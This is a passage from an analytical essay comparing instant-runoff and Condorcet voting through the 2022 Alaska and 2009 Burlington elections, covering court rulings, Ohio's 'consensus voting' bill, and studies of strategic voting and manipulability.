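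When three candidates form a cycle, the rule elects whoever leads on first preferences. Suppose A leads, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. B and C are the bottom two, so B eliminates C, the only candidate who could beat A, and A then beats B to win. Using first preferences to decide an election that the pairwise contests can't may appeal to people who care about core support.

Bristow-Johnson also says that pairwise counts are easier to check because each polling place can publish its totals for anyone to add up, whereas IRV requires officials to bring the ballots or their data together. With only three candidates, however, polling places could also publish everything needed for an IRV count. First-preference totals show who comes last, and the pairwise totals for the other two candidates show who wins the final round.

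### Bracket voting

In *Bracket Voting*, Foley proposes a knockout tournament for elections with four finalists, such as Alaska's. The leader in the primary meets the fourth-place candidate in one semifinal, and the second-place candidate meets the third in the other. The winners meet in a final. Officials could determine the results of all three contests from one set of ranked ballots, or hold the semifinals in September and the final in November.

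A Condorcet winner beats every opponent, so the draw makes no difference to that candidate. The method also needs no separate rule for cycles, since a tournament always produces a champion. But when there is a cycle, the draw can decide the election. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Whoever meets D in the semifinal wins. If A meets D, B beats C in the other semifinal and then loses to A. If B meets D, C beats A and then loses to B.

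Foley thinks voters would accept such results because they know them from sport, where a champion doesn't have to beat the loser of the other semifinal. He argues that when no candidate beats all the others, the most one can ask for is a fair procedure. But a candidate who lost because of the draw could point to a majority who preferred them to the winner. The stakes are also usually higher than in sport, because voters have to live under the winner's policies for four years.

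### "Consensus choice" in Ohio

In 2026, advocates of Condorcet voting were using the name "consensus choice", as Foley explains in Social Impact Review's *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*. He considers IRV better than the usual American system but still inadequate, because it can eliminate the candidate who would win every head-to-head contest. The word "consensus" overstates what the method requires, since a Condorcet winner needs only a bare majority of those who express a preference in each pair. Begich, for example, led Peltola by 52.5 to 47.5 percent.

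State Senator Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, introduced Senate Bill 395 on April 7, 2026, to establish a "consensus voting" system, according to the Ohio Senate's *Blessing Introduces Bill Establishing a Consensus Voting System in Ohio* (2026). Ohio had just banned ranked-choice voting. Blessing voted for the ban, but he says the problems ranked-choice voting was meant to solve are real.

Under his bill, a primary would send three candidates, A, B and C, to the general election. Instead of ranking them, voters would choose between A and B, between A and C, and between B and C. According to an official Ohio Legislature analysis, a candidate who wins both of their matchups is elected. If nobody does, the candidate with the smallest margin of loss wins, a rule called minimax.

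Foley and Maskin favor this kind of ballot because it takes attention away from first choices and makes the results easy to follow on election night. The published totals would be three head-to-head scores, so a winner like Begich would no longer appear to have come last. That might reduce the public resistance that Dennis predicts. The drawback, as Foley acknowledged in 2023, is length. Each office requires three questions with three candidates, six with four, and ten with five. Voters can also contradict themselves, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three questions form a cycle.

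The original bill covered congressional, state and local offices. The substitute version, the Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. S. B. No. 395*, covers only Congress and certain state offices. The Ohio Legislature lists the bill as in a Senate committee, with no vote in either chamber. No other state appears to have considered a bill under this name in 2025 or 2026, and no government appears to have adopted the method.

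## Should supporters of a third major candidate help choose between the other two?

Defenders of IRV and of Condorcet methods agree about most of the ballots in a pairwise contest. As Hyman and colleagues point out, both sides count every voter who doesn't prefer another major candidate to both candidates in the contest. They disagree only about whether to count the voters who do. In Alaska's special election, those were Palin's supporters when the choice was between Begich and Peltola, and Peltola's supporters when it was between Begich and Palin. Begich wins if their ballots count, and Peltola wins if they don't.

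Neither the core support criterion nor Foley and Maskin's majority will principle can settle this question, because each only restates its own side's counting rule. Both sides therefore need an independent reason. Bristow-Johnson argues that every voter's preference should count equally, while Hyman and colleagues appeal to freedom of association.

### The argument from freedom of association

A majority is always a majority of some group, often one smaller than the whole electorate. Only party members vote in a closed primary, and only a party's own legislators vote when its parliamentary caucus elects a leader. Hyman and colleagues use primaries and caucuses to argue that most societies build freedom of association into their idea of majority rule. That freedom includes the freedom not to associate, so people who share a cause may make some decisions without outsiders. If this is legitimate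 in a primary, then leaving some ballots out of a contest between two candidates isn't unfair in itself. Its fairness depends on whether the society thinks the excluded voters belong in that contest.

Ranked ballots alone can't show whether a third major candidate's supporters should help choose between the other two, because that depends on what the candidates and their supporters stand for. The paper therefore defends IRV only in some circumstances, and describes the political context that, it argues, justifies the Alaskan result.

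IRV left Peltola's supporters out of the contest between Begich and Palin, who were both Republicans. Hyman and colleagues think it can be appropriate for Republicans to choose their own candidate without interference from Democrats. IRV also left Palin's supporters out of the contest between Begich and Peltola. They also argue that voters who oppose Donald Trump may choose a candidate without interference from his supporters. (The paper names Begich and Palin here, but the argument only makes sense for Begich and Peltola.) Begich's supporters did take part in the contest between Peltola and Palin, because he was a minor candidate compared with both and his supporters seemed more willing to back someone else.

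On these ballots, leaving Democrats out of the choice between Palin and Begich gives the same result as a closed Republican primary followed by a general election. Palin beats Begich among voters who ranked a Republican first, and Peltola beats Palin when everyone votes. Many Americans would consider a closed primary and a general election an ordinary, fair way to fill a seat in Congress, which gives them some reason to accept the IRV result too.

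The claim about Trump is harder to accept. Of Begich's 53,810 supporters, 27,053 ranked Palin second, so just over half of these supposed opponents of Trump preferred Palin, whom he had endorsed, to Peltola, the Democrat. No party or caucus united them with Peltola's supporters. The comparison with a primary doesn't need this claim, because once Republicans have chosen Palin, Begich never faces Peltola. But the core support criterion applies to every pair of candidates, so anyone who defends it also has to justify excluding Palin's supporters from the choice between Begich and Peltola.

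The argument fits Burlington less well than Alaska. Montroll, Kiss and Wright came from three different parties, so no two of them would have faced each other in a party primary. A city also has to choose its counting rule before it knows who will run.

### Who ranked a second candidate

Hyman and colleagues compare what share of each candidate's supporters ranked a second candidate to show that Begich's supporters were more willing to back someone else. The Burlington ballots allow a similar comparison among the last three candidates.

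| Election | Last-placed candidate's supporters | IRV winner's supporters | Losing finalist's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 2022 | Begich, 79% | Peltola, 69% | Palin, 64% |
| Burlington, 2009 | Montroll, 82% | Kiss, 81% | Wright, 61% |

The differences in the Alaskan figures are a weak reason to exclude any candidate's supporters from the choice between the other two. In absolute numbers, more of Peltola's supporters (52,052) than Begich's (42,520) ranked one of the other two candidates. Voters who don't want to choose between the other two can leave the rest of the ballot blank, as 21,272 Palin supporters did, so ignoring the preferences of the 37,701 Palin supporters who did choose does not protect anyone's freedom not to associate.

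IRV doesn't take into account what percentage of each candidate's supporters ranked another of the three. In Burlington, Kiss's supporters were almost as likely as Montroll's to do so, yet IRV used the lower choices of Montroll's supporters and ignored those of Kiss's. If every Palin supporter had ranked a second candidate, IRV would still have ignored those choices.

The counting rule may cause some of the gap. Under IRV, supporters of a candidate who is likely to reach the final round have little reason to rank anyone else, because officials will probably never read their lower rankings.

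### Choosing a nominee and filling an office

A party's nominee speaks for the party, but the winner of a general election governs everyone, including people who wanted somebody else. Whether Begich or Peltola won the seat, the winner would also represent Palin's supporters, so their preference between the two seems as relevant as anyone's.

A defender of IRV can answer that Palin's supporters did help decide who would govern them. Their ballots counted for Palin in both rounds, and she lost the final by only 5,240 votes. They would have had no more say in a separate runoff between Palin and Peltola. This shows that IRV didn't disenfranchise them, but it doesn't justify ignoring their preference between Begich and Peltola once Palin had lost.

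American courts also distinguish between nominating and electing. In *California Democratic Party v. Jones* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's blanket primary by seven votes to two. The primary let every voter choose among all parties' candidates, and the leading candidate from each party became its nominee. Four parties objected to outsiders choosing their nominees, and in one survey 37 percent of Republicans had said they planned to vote in the Democratic primary for governor. The Court reasoned that "a corollary of the right to associate is the right not to associate," and gave no weight to the state's argument that the system would produce more representative officials.

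This is very close to the principle in the defense of IRV, but the ruling depends on the primary's role in choosing party nominees. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that an election "is a public affair". The majority agreed, adding only that it is also a party affair when it determines a party's nominee. They suggested that California could instead hold a nonpartisan primary, in which anyone may vote for any candidate and the leading candidates advance regardless of party.

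Washington State adopted such a primary in 2004, with two places in the general election. In *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the system, again by seven to two, because the primary didn't choose any party's nominee. The parties had sued before the state first used the system, so the Court left open whether voters would in practice mistake a candidate's stated party preference for the party's approval.

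Alaska's open primary works the same way, with four places instead of two. In *Kohlhaas v. State of Alaska* (2022), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the primary does not burden a party's right to choose a standard-bearer, since parties can still choose one through their own primary, caucus or straw poll. The state's primary therefore made neither Begich nor Palin the Republican nominee, and their contest was not legally an internal party matter.

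The right of association also protects a party that wants to let outsiders in. The Alaska Supreme Court had earlier struck down one law that stopped parties from sharing a primary ballot and another that stopped the Democrats from letting independents run in their primary. Both rulings let the party decide whom to admit, but no group makes that decision under IRV, which leaves out Palin's supporters even if Begich would welcome their help, as general-election candidates usually do.

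A party's right of association also does not settle how votes inside the party should be counted. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, describes a 2018 ruling that ranked-choice voting in a primary did not improperly infringe a party's association rights.

None of this refutes Hyman and colleagues, who write about what a society may reasonably think, not what the US Constitution requires. A society could give political groups more protection than the courts do, but Alaska doesn't look like such a society. Giessel and Wielechowski, state senators who favor the present system, write in *The Alaska Model For Democracy In Elections* that Alaskans could vote in some form of open primary for most of the state's history. The state gave this up in 2000 because of the California ruling, and voters brought an open primary back twenty years later.

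They also report that nearly 60 percent of Alaskans belong to neither major party, so the people who ranked Begich or Palin first probably included many who weren't Republicans. The state party had endorsed Begich, so the choice that IRV supposedly protected differed from the party's. A defender can reply, as the U.S. Supreme Court did to California, that an endorsement by leaders is no substitute for a choice by members, but IRV doesn't separate members' votes from anyone else's.

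The 2020 initiative's stated aims, which the Alaska Supreme Court quotes, also fit badly with leaving a third candidate's supporters out of the choice between the other two. Two of those aims were to elect officials whose values more broadly reflect those of the electorate, and to let Alaskans vote for the candidates closest to their values without risking the election of those furthest from them. The 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second unintentionally took that risk, and their last choice won.

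One could argue instead that the open primary makes IRV's exclusions more necessary. If the state no longer lets Republicans choose a single candidate beforehand, the general election must also serve as a primary. IRV happened to do this in August 2022, but it doesn't do so reliably. In Alaska's US Senate race that November, the Democrat Pat Chesbro finished behind two Republicans, Lisa Murkowski and Kelly Tshibaka. IRV eliminated Chesbro and let her supporters help choose between them. If Democrats shouldn't interfere in a choice between Republicans, IRV should not have let them do so in that race.

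### Who counts as a major candidate

The argument is stronger without party labels. On this version, supporters of a candidate still in contention are rivals of the other candidates' supporters, so they shouldn't help choose between those candidates. Once their own candidate is eliminated, they become potential allies of either side and may help choose. By this reasoning, Chesbro's supporters were entitled to choose between Murkowski and Tshibaka, and Begich's supporters between Peltola and Palin.

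This version depends on a good way of telling which candidates are in contention. The core support criterion decides this by the final order, which itself depends on which ballots the criterion counts in each contest. The definition is circular but consistent, because only one order fits the ballots. Still, Palin was major relative to Begich only because she led him by 5,163 first preferences. If a few thousand voters had swapped the two on their ballots, her remaining supporters would have become potential allies and helped elect Begich, even though the Republican Party, Trump's endorsement and everyone's opinion of Peltola would have been the same.

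A defender can point out that every threshold produces near misses. A person who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, and the candidate who finishes fifth in Alaska's primary may be only a handful of votes behind the fourth. Using the ballots to determine who is major is also fairer than having officials draw up a list before the election, because the officials might favor their friends.

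Those are good reasons for using the ballots, but they don't show that last place is the right test of who is out of contention. Palin had 31.3 percent of first preferences and Begich 28.5, so it is hard to believe that only one of them was in contention. The test works better in Dennis's example, where the candidates have 49, 48 and 3 percent and the top two are clearly the contenders. The association argument is therefore more convincing when the Condorcet winner is far behind in first preferences than in close three-way races like those in Alaska and Burlington.

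In Alaska, the two exclusions were also linked. Palin finished above Begich only because IRV left Peltola's supporters out of that contest. If they had been included, Begich would have beaten her easily. If that result had put Palin last, she would have been the minor candidate relative to Peltola, and her supporters could have helped Begich beat Peltola. So Peltola won partly because IRV did not count the preference of Peltola's supporters for Begich over Palin, even though that exclusion was meant to protect Republicans from Democrats.

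### Lower choices that officials never read

An IRV count can give a voter no say between the other two candidates even if the ballot is never exhausted. If the voter's first choice reaches the final round, officials never count the second choice. Most lawsuits, however, have been about exhausted ballots.

San Francisco let voters rank only three candidates. In a 22-candidate race for its Board of Supervisors in 2004, more than 37 percent of ballots were exhausted by the last stage, and the margin of victory was 311 votes. Several voters argued that the city had in effect discarded such ballots. In *Dudum v. Arntz* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held instead that exhausted ballots count as votes for losing candidates, just as votes for losers do in a plurality election. The Alaska Supreme Court later adopted the same view.

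Something similar happened in Maine's 2018 election for its Second Congressional District. Bruce Poliquin, the Republican incumbent, led the first count but lost to Jared Golden after transfers, by 50.62 to 49.38 percent of the ballots still in the count. Golden's final total was 49.2 percent of all ballots cast. Poliquin and three other voters sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine ruled against them in *Baber v. Dunlap* (2018). *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a brief by the state's lawyers in a later case, notes that the court found no violation of equal protection, due process or the First Amendment.

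Palin's supporters had a different problem, because their ballots weren't exhausted. The closest argument to their complaint was another one from the San Francisco case, where the voters who sued said that people whose favorite stays in the race have a vote counted for one candidate, while others may have votes counted for three. The Ninth Circuit replied that every ballot is one vote at each step, with the same weight. Minnesota's Supreme Court had said much the same in 2009. On this reasoning, a voter loses nothing when officials don't read a second choice, because the ballot still counts for the first.

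That answers the charge that some people get extra votes, but not a Palin supporter's request for an equal say between Begich and Peltola. None of these rulings decides whether voters have a right to that. The Ninth Circuit expressed no view on features of the system beyond those it had discussed. It mentioned Condorcet voting only in a footnote, noting that the method can elect someone with few first-place votes or fail to produce a winner.

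The Alaska Supreme Court read a ranked ballot as a statement that the voter likes Alpha best but, if Alpha cannot win, prefers Bravo to Charlie. This reading only appears to support IRV. A conditional preference has no force until its condition is met, but in the special election the condition was met, because Palin couldn't win. IRV had eliminated Begich before the final round showed this, so the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could no longer help him beat Peltola. The court had decided the case in January 2022, before Alaska had used the system, and its full opinion that October doesn't discuss the special election.

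Pildes and Parsons (2021), in *The Legality of Ranked-Choice Voting*, report that state and federal courts had until then rejected every challenge to the method under the US Constitution. Judges gave governments wide freedom to choose among voting systems and mostly declined to say which is best. The rulings are therefore good evidence that a government may use IRV, but not that it should. Courts would probably also allow a Condorcet method in a general election because, like IRV, it wouldn't choose a party's nominee.

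### Churchill's opposite complaint

In June 1931, Winston Churchill spoke in the House of Commons against a Labour government's bill to elect members of parliament by IRV. He complained that "the most worthless votes given for the most worthless candidates" would decide a hundred or more seats. Advocates of Condorcet methods object instead that IRV gives too little say to supporters of the leading candidates.

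Both complaints make sense if one counts the pairwise contests in which each voter takes part. The table assumes three candidates and complete ballots.

| Rule | Contests that count the last-placed candidate's supporters | Contests that count everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 2 | 2 |
| IRV | 3 | 2 |
| Condorcet methods | 3 | 3 |

Plurality voting compares candidates on first preferences alone, so each ballot counts only in the two contests that involve the voter's favorite. A Condorcet method also counts each ballot in the contest between the other two candidates. IRV does this only for voters whose favorite has the fewest first preferences.

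Churchill was right that supporters of an eliminated candidate can decide the result, as Montroll's did in Burlington when they put Kiss ahead of Wright. But each of their ballots counts once in the final round, like everyone else's, so he was wrong if he meant that these voters get extra weight. "Worthless" is also a poor description of Montroll, or of any other Condorcet winner whom IRV eliminates.

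Hyman and colleagues reply to Churchill that people should be able to rank a minor candidate first without losing their influence over the choice between major ones. Once their favorite has lost, the remaining contest is the only one they can still affect. But by the end of the count, the 58,973 people who ranked Palin first also had no chance of electing their favorite, and their lower choices were never read. A society that dislikes this unequal treatment can remove it by reading nobody's lower choices, as plurality voting does, or by reading everyone's.

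### What each rule asks a society to believe

IRV is the right rule only if people see an election as a contest between camps, which voters join by naming a first choice. On this view, a camp's members should not help choose between its rivals while their own candidate is still in the race. People also have to accept that vote totals alone decide which camps stay in contention, even when two are nearly equal, and that supporters of the losing finalist get no further say. This view is easier to accept where each camp is well organized and there is good reason to distrust what it says about its rivals.

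Supporting a Condorcet method requires believing that everyone governed by the winner deserves an equal say between every pair of candidates, even if they dislike both. It also requires accepting that a party's opponents may decide which of its candidates succeeds. Palin led Begich among Alaskans who ranked a Republican first, but including the preferences of Peltola's supporters would have put Begich ahead. Some Republicans would reasonably resent that, but for an office that governs everyone, it seems easier to justify than ignoring voters' lower rankings because their favorite came second instead of third.

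Someone can accept both ideas and apply them at different stages. Each party could choose one nominee without outsiders, and the general election could then count every voter in every pair. If the Alaskans who ranked a Republican first in August 2022 had voted in an earlier Republican primary with the same preferences, Palin would have won it and Begich would not have been on the general election ballot. Peltola would still have won the general election.

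## How each method changes the way people vote

Begich and Montroll were the Condorcet winners on ballots that people marked for an IRV count. If voters had known that officials would compare the candidates in pairs, some might have ranked them differently, and the ballots might have shown another Condorcet winner or none. Many defenders of IRV expect strategic voting to have this effect under a Condorcet method. Condorcet advocates reply that IRV also gives voters reasons to misstate their preferences.

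### Whether a second choice can hurt the first

A voting method satisfies later-no-harm if adding a lower choice to a ballot never hurts a candidate ranked above it. IRV satisfies it because officials read a lower choice only after they have eliminated every candidate ranked above it. A Palin supporter in Alaska could rank Begich second without hurting Palin's chances.

No Condorcet method can guarantee later-no-harm, which means that ranking additional candidates lower on a ballot never hurts the candidates ranked above them. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, proves that if voters may leave candidates off their ballots, no "proper" election rule can satisfy later-no-harm and also elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A rule is proper if it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, depends only on the proportions of each kind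 of ballot, and almost never produces a tie in a large election.

His proof starts from ballots in these proportions.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | A only |
| 3 | B only |
| 3 | C only |
| 2 | A-C-B |
| 2 | B-A-C |
| 2 | C-B-A |

The three candidates are in identical positions, so a proper rule must declare a tie. But ties are rare, so some tiny change in the proportions must produce a winner. Suppose the winner is A, and the voters who marked only A now rank B second and C third. B then beats A by 7 to 5 and beats C by 8 to 7, and the change in proportions is too small to reverse either result. A Condorcet method must therefore elect B, so A's supporters have made A lose by adding a second choice. The same argument works if the first winner is B or C.

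Under a Condorcet method, ranking a second choice can hurt a voter's first choice only if the first choice would otherwise have won without being the Condorcet winner, usually in a cycle. If A is the Condorcet winner, nothing A's supporters rank below A can hurt A, because it doesn't change any of A's pairwise contests. Warren, a council member of Britain's Electoral Reform Society, gives an example with 99 ballots in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 50 to 49. If the rule for cycles elects A, a single voter who ranks the candidates A-B-C instead of A-C-B makes A lose, because B becomes the Condorcet winner.

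Woodall takes his theorem to mean that electing the Condorcet winner is not desirable when voters may leave candidates off their ballots, but he doesn't regard later-no-harm as essential. His less technical *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (1996) recommends a method of his own over IRV. That method also violates later-no-harm, but it satisfies five forms of monotonicity that IRV doesn't.

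### Burying a strong rival

Under a Condorcet method, a voter's lower choices can also help their favorite, which gives voters a reason to misreport them. Burying means insincerely ranking a favorite's strong rival below weaker candidates. Dennis illustrates it with an example of 100 voters, whose honest rankings are as follows.

| First | Second | Third | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 46 |
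| B | A | C | 44 |
| C | A | B | 5 |
| C | B | A | 5 |

A wins under both methods. Suppose B's 44 supporters now rank C second and A last, and A's 46 supporters then rank C second and B last.

| Ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C | Minimax | IRV fallback | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 51–49 | 90–10 | 90–10 | A | A | A |
| B's supporters bury A | 51–49 | 46–54 | 90–10 | B | A | A |
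| Both camps bury | 51–49 | 46–54 | 44–56 | C | C | C is removed, A wins |

When only B's supporters bury, the pairwise results form a cycle. Minimax elects B, whose only defeat is by 2 votes, while A loses to C by 8. Borda elimination and methods that use IRV to resolve cycles both remove C and elect A, so B's supporters gain nothing under them.

If A's and B's supporters bury each other's candidate by ranking that candidate below C, C wins every pairwise contest. Every Condorcet method then elects C, even though C is the true last choice of 90 of the 100 voters. IRV still elects A because it never counts the second choices of A's and B's supporters.

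Dennis compares this to a game of chicken between the two campaigns. A's supporters can't save A, because they already rank A first and can change only the contest between B and C. They can let B win or give the election to C. Dennis credits the idea to the political scientist Burt Monroe, who calls candidates like C "turkeys". Monroe proposed a criterion that a method passes if it can't elect the voters' least preferred candidate when everyone votes strategically. Dennis reports that IRV passes and Condorcet methods fail.

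In this example, however, minimax elects B only if at least 42 of B's 44 supporters bury A. C wins every pair only if at least 41 supporters of each main candidate rank C, whom they dislike, above their real second choice. For minimax to elect B, the number of voters who bury A must be more than half the sum of A's honest leads over B and C, which are 2 and 80 here. If A led C by only 20 votes, 12 would be enough. Burying is therefore easier when the third candidate is fairly strong, but that strength also makes the tactic riskier for the voters who use it.

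The Ohio bill uses minimax and would put three candidates on the general election ballot. Its separate questions about each pair don't prevent burying, because a supporter of B who prefers A to C can still answer that C is better than A.

### Marking only one candidate

Bullet voting, or ranking only one candidate, is a milder tactic because the ballot contains nothing false. Dennis argues that Condorcet methods encourage it, since ranking a second choice may hurt the first. In his first example, 46 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 44 B-C-A and 10 C-A-B. He says A wins if A's supporters bullet vote. But A also wins on the honest ballots under minimax, Borda elimination and the IRV fallback, so A's supporters would gain nothing from bullet voting under those rules.

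His second example is more convincing. When voters rank honestly, 35 put A first, 33 put B first and 32 put C first. Of A's supporters, 18 rank B second and 17 rank C second. Of B's supporters, 19 rank C second and 14 rank A second. Of C's supporters, 18 rank B second and 14 rank A second. B beats each rival by 51 to 49 and also wins under IRV, while A loses to both B and C. If all 100 voters mark only their favorite, A beats both B and C.

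IRV would also elect A on those ballots, but Dennis argues that voters would be more likely to cast them under a Condorcet method. In this example, if supporters of every candidate are equally likely to bullet vote, A overtakes B only when more than half of them do. McCune and Wilson put the typical share in close American three-way races at about 35 percent, and at that rate B would still win.

A Condorcet method might also encourage some supporters of leading candidates to rank more candidates, because it always counts their second choices and IRV often doesn't. It is hard to predict whether this incentive would outweigh the fear that ranking others could hurt a favorite.

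### Could Peltola's supporters have stopped Begich?

In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich beat Palin head-to-head by 101,217 to 63,618, largely because 47,407 of Peltola's supporters ranked him second. If enough of them had buried Begich by ranking Palin second instead, the ballots could have produced a cycle, and the winner could have depended on the rule for resolving it.

| Peltola supporters who bury Begich | Minimax elects | IRV fallback elects |
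|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,799 | Begich | Begich |
| 18,800 to 21,419 | Begich | Peltola |
| 21,420 or more | Palin | Peltola |

Each Peltola supporter who moves Palin above Begich takes a vote from Begich and gives one to Palin in their head-to-head count, so 18,800 such voters would turn his lead of 37,599 into a one-vote defeat. This creates a cycle, because Begich still beats Peltola and Peltola still beats Palin. The IRV fallback would then elect Peltola, as the real count did. Minimax would elect Begich while his loss to Palin was the smallest defeat, but it would elect Palin once that loss exceeded 5,240 votes, the margin by which she lost to Peltola. Under minimax, this tactic could have elected the candidate most of Peltola's supporters liked least.

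The 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second could also have triggered the IRV fallback without ranking anyone insincerely. If 37,600 of them had left Begich off their ballots, Palin would have beaten him by one vote and the fallback would have elected Peltola. Ranking Begich second would therefore have hurt Peltola under that rule, giving these voters a reason to leave him off that they did not have under IRV.

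As the Condorcet winner, Begich was fairly safe against a few strategic voters but not against a large, organized campaign. For the strategy to work under the IRV fallback, about 40 percent of the Peltola supporters who ranked him second would have had to rank him below Palin, or 79 percent would have had to leave him off their ballots. They would also have needed to be confident that Peltola would beat Palin, because a Palin win would have given them their third choice instead of their second. A Peltola supporter who thought Begich nearly as good as Peltola would have had little reason to take that risk.

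### Deserting a favorite or staying home under IRV

Under later-no-harm, listing a lower choice can't hurt a candidate the voter ranked higher, but the ballot can still lead to a result the voter likes less. The 34,049 Alaskans who ranked Palin first and Begich second didn't hurt Palin by listing Begich. They did help elect Peltola, their last choice, by putting Palin first.

Palin led Begich by 5,163 first preferences. Each voter who ranked Palin first and Begich second would have cut that lead by two by ranking Begich first instead. If 2,582 of these voters, fewer than 8 percent, had switched, they could have eliminated Palin and elected Begich. Voting theorists call this tactic, in which voters get a better result by not ranking their favorite first, compromising.

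Palin supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola could also have elected Begich by staying home. This would have taken twice as many voters as switching their first preference to Begich, because an absent voter takes a vote from Palin but gives none to Begich. If 5,164 people who ranked the candidates Palin-Begich-Peltola had not voted, Palin would have had 53,809 first preferences to Begich's 53,810 and been eliminated. Even without their votes in the final round, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,695 to 79,451. Begich would have won with any number of these voters absent from 5,164 to 8,407. Graham-Squire and McCune, who use 6,000 in their example, call this a no-show paradox. In 2022, they described it as the first documented case in an American ranked-choice election.

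In Burlington, 371 of the 1,510 people who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss last could have elected Montroll by ranking him first instead. If people in this group had stayed home, Montroll would have won only if some of Wright's other supporters had stayed home too.

Under a Condorcet method, honest voters in Alaska and Burlington would not have needed to abandon their favorite. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, proves that compromising cannot defeat an honest Condorcet winner. People who prefer Y to the winner X already rank Y above X, so moving Y to the top doesn't change any of X's head-to-head contests. Staying home can help voters only if there is a cycle either with their ballots or without them. Hervé Moulin has proved that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet method sometimes rewards abstention.

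IRV also allows a less obvious tactic called push-over, in which voters support a weak opponent so that their favorite faces an easier final round. Suppose the 2,582 Palin supporters had deserted her, leaving Begich ahead of her by one vote. Two of Peltola's supporters could have reversed the result by putting Palin first, which would have eliminated Begich and let Peltola beat Palin. The tactic requires unusually accurate information, and it backfires if the weak opponent wins.

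Dennis accepts that IRV has its own strategies but considers them too counterintuitive for campaigns to recommend. That seems right for push-over and staying home, but less convincing for desertion, because voters already know the tactic of voting for the stronger of two acceptable candidates from plurality elections. A July poll had also shown Begich ahead of Peltola 57 to 43 in a final round.

### How often insincere voting could work

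Researchers usually measure a method's vulnerability to strategic voting by how often a group of voters could get a result they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. Green-Armytage measured this for eight methods, using preferences from a computer model and from American National Election Studies surveys, in which people rate politicians from 0 to 100. The surveys gave him 931 imaginary three-candidate elections among politicians such as Ronald Reagan and Ted Kennedy.

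Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 methods in a similar way. Their main source was 610 surveys of German voters, from which they built 126,637 three-candidate elections.

| Source of preferences | IRV | Minimax | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| American surveys | 3.1% | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| German surveys | 2.0% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Model with four political dimensions | 3.1% | 19.8% | 21.2% |
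| Model with one political dimension | 17.1% | 15.3% | 28.2% |

The table gives the share of three-candidate elections in which manipulation was possible. The model figures come from Green-Armytage's simulations with 99 voters.

IRV resists manipulation much better than minimax, except when all the candidates and voters are on a single line. The center squeeze is more common in that case, and voters can manipulate every squeeze with complete ballots because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the IRV winner. Those voters can elect the Condorcet winner by all ranking that candidate first.

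Different tactics work under the two methods. In the American surveys, burying could change the winner in 20.9 percent of minimax elections, and deserting a favorite could do so in only 0.8 percent. Under IRV the figures were zero and 2.0 percent. Simple tactics were also more effective against minimax. Green-Armytage found that, in the American elections that any tactic could change, voters could succeed just by ranking their preferred challenger first and the candidate who would win under honest voting last in 98 percent of cases under minimax, but only 60 percent under IRV. Dennis is therefore right that the easy strategies mostly threaten Condorcet methods, at least for minimax.

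These figures don't apply to every Condorcet method. In the German data, Green-Armytage and colleagues found that the Condorcet method with an IRV fallback was manipulable in 2.0 percent of elections, the same as IRV. They also proved that with three candidates and complete ballots, the two methods are manipulable in exactly the same elections.

In a center squeeze, the IRV winner's supporters can elect their candidate under the fallback method by ranking the other finalist second and the Condorcet winner last. The two finalists together have more than two thirds of the first preferences, so the other finalist now beats the Condorcet winner. This creates a cycle, so the method uses IRV, which elects the original IRV winner.

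Adding a pairwise check to IRV therefore changes which voters would have to vote strategically to change the result, but it doesn't create more elections that voters could manipulate. In Alaska, under IRV, 2,582 of Palin's supporters would have had to rank Begich first instead of her to elect him. Under the fallback method, Begich wins on honest ballots, and 18,800 of Peltola's supporters would have had to rank him below Palin, against their real preference, to stop him from winning.

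### Recent work on why IRV is hard to manipulate

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) explains why IRV resists manipulation. With three candidates, IRV is safe from manipulation if the Condorcet winner has more than a third of the first preferences. Voters who prefer a rival already rank someone else first, so they can't reduce the winner's first preferences, and a candidate with more than a third can't be eliminated in the first round. Durand calls such a candidate a Super Condorcet Winner. With more candidates, the winner must also have an above-average share of first preferences in every smaller field that includes them.

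Durand tested this on 2,243 sets of rankings from Netflix data and 162 from FairVote, with slight variations on each. IRV was safe from manipulation in 95.87 percent of the Netflix cases and 96.30 percent of the FairVote cases. Nearly all the safe cases had a Super Condorcet Winner. Having such a winner also protects several methods that combine IRV with a pairwise check.

Minimax needs a stronger condition. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, shows that with three candidates, a Condorcet winner is safe under minimax if more voters rank them first than prefer any one rival to them. If a candidate has 40 percent of first preferences and beats each rival by 55 to 45, IRV is certainly safe from manipulation, but minimax may not be.

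In the model Durand uses, each voter adopts one common ranking with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a ranking at random. As the electorate grows, IRV becomes safe from manipulation if that probability is above zero. With three candidates, minimax, Borda elimination and plurality voting become safe only if it is above one in seven. The model is deliberately simple rather than realistic, but Durand finds that it predicts the order in which most methods rank on the same real data.

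All these studies count an election as manipulable if any group could change the result, however many people it takes and however much they would need to know. Dennis's example, in which 42 of 44 supporters must act together, therefore counts the same as one in which a handful could do it. The studies also don't account for how other voters might respond. Green-Armytage and colleagues say that they measure whether manipulation is possible, and that finding out how often it happens is a much harder problem.

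### What real voters might do

Some defenders of IRV argue that the case for Condorcet methods relies on unrealistic assumptions about how people vote. They say that no Condorcet method can guarantee the election of a genuine Condorcet winner, and that in real conditions such a method might elect someone most voters oppose.

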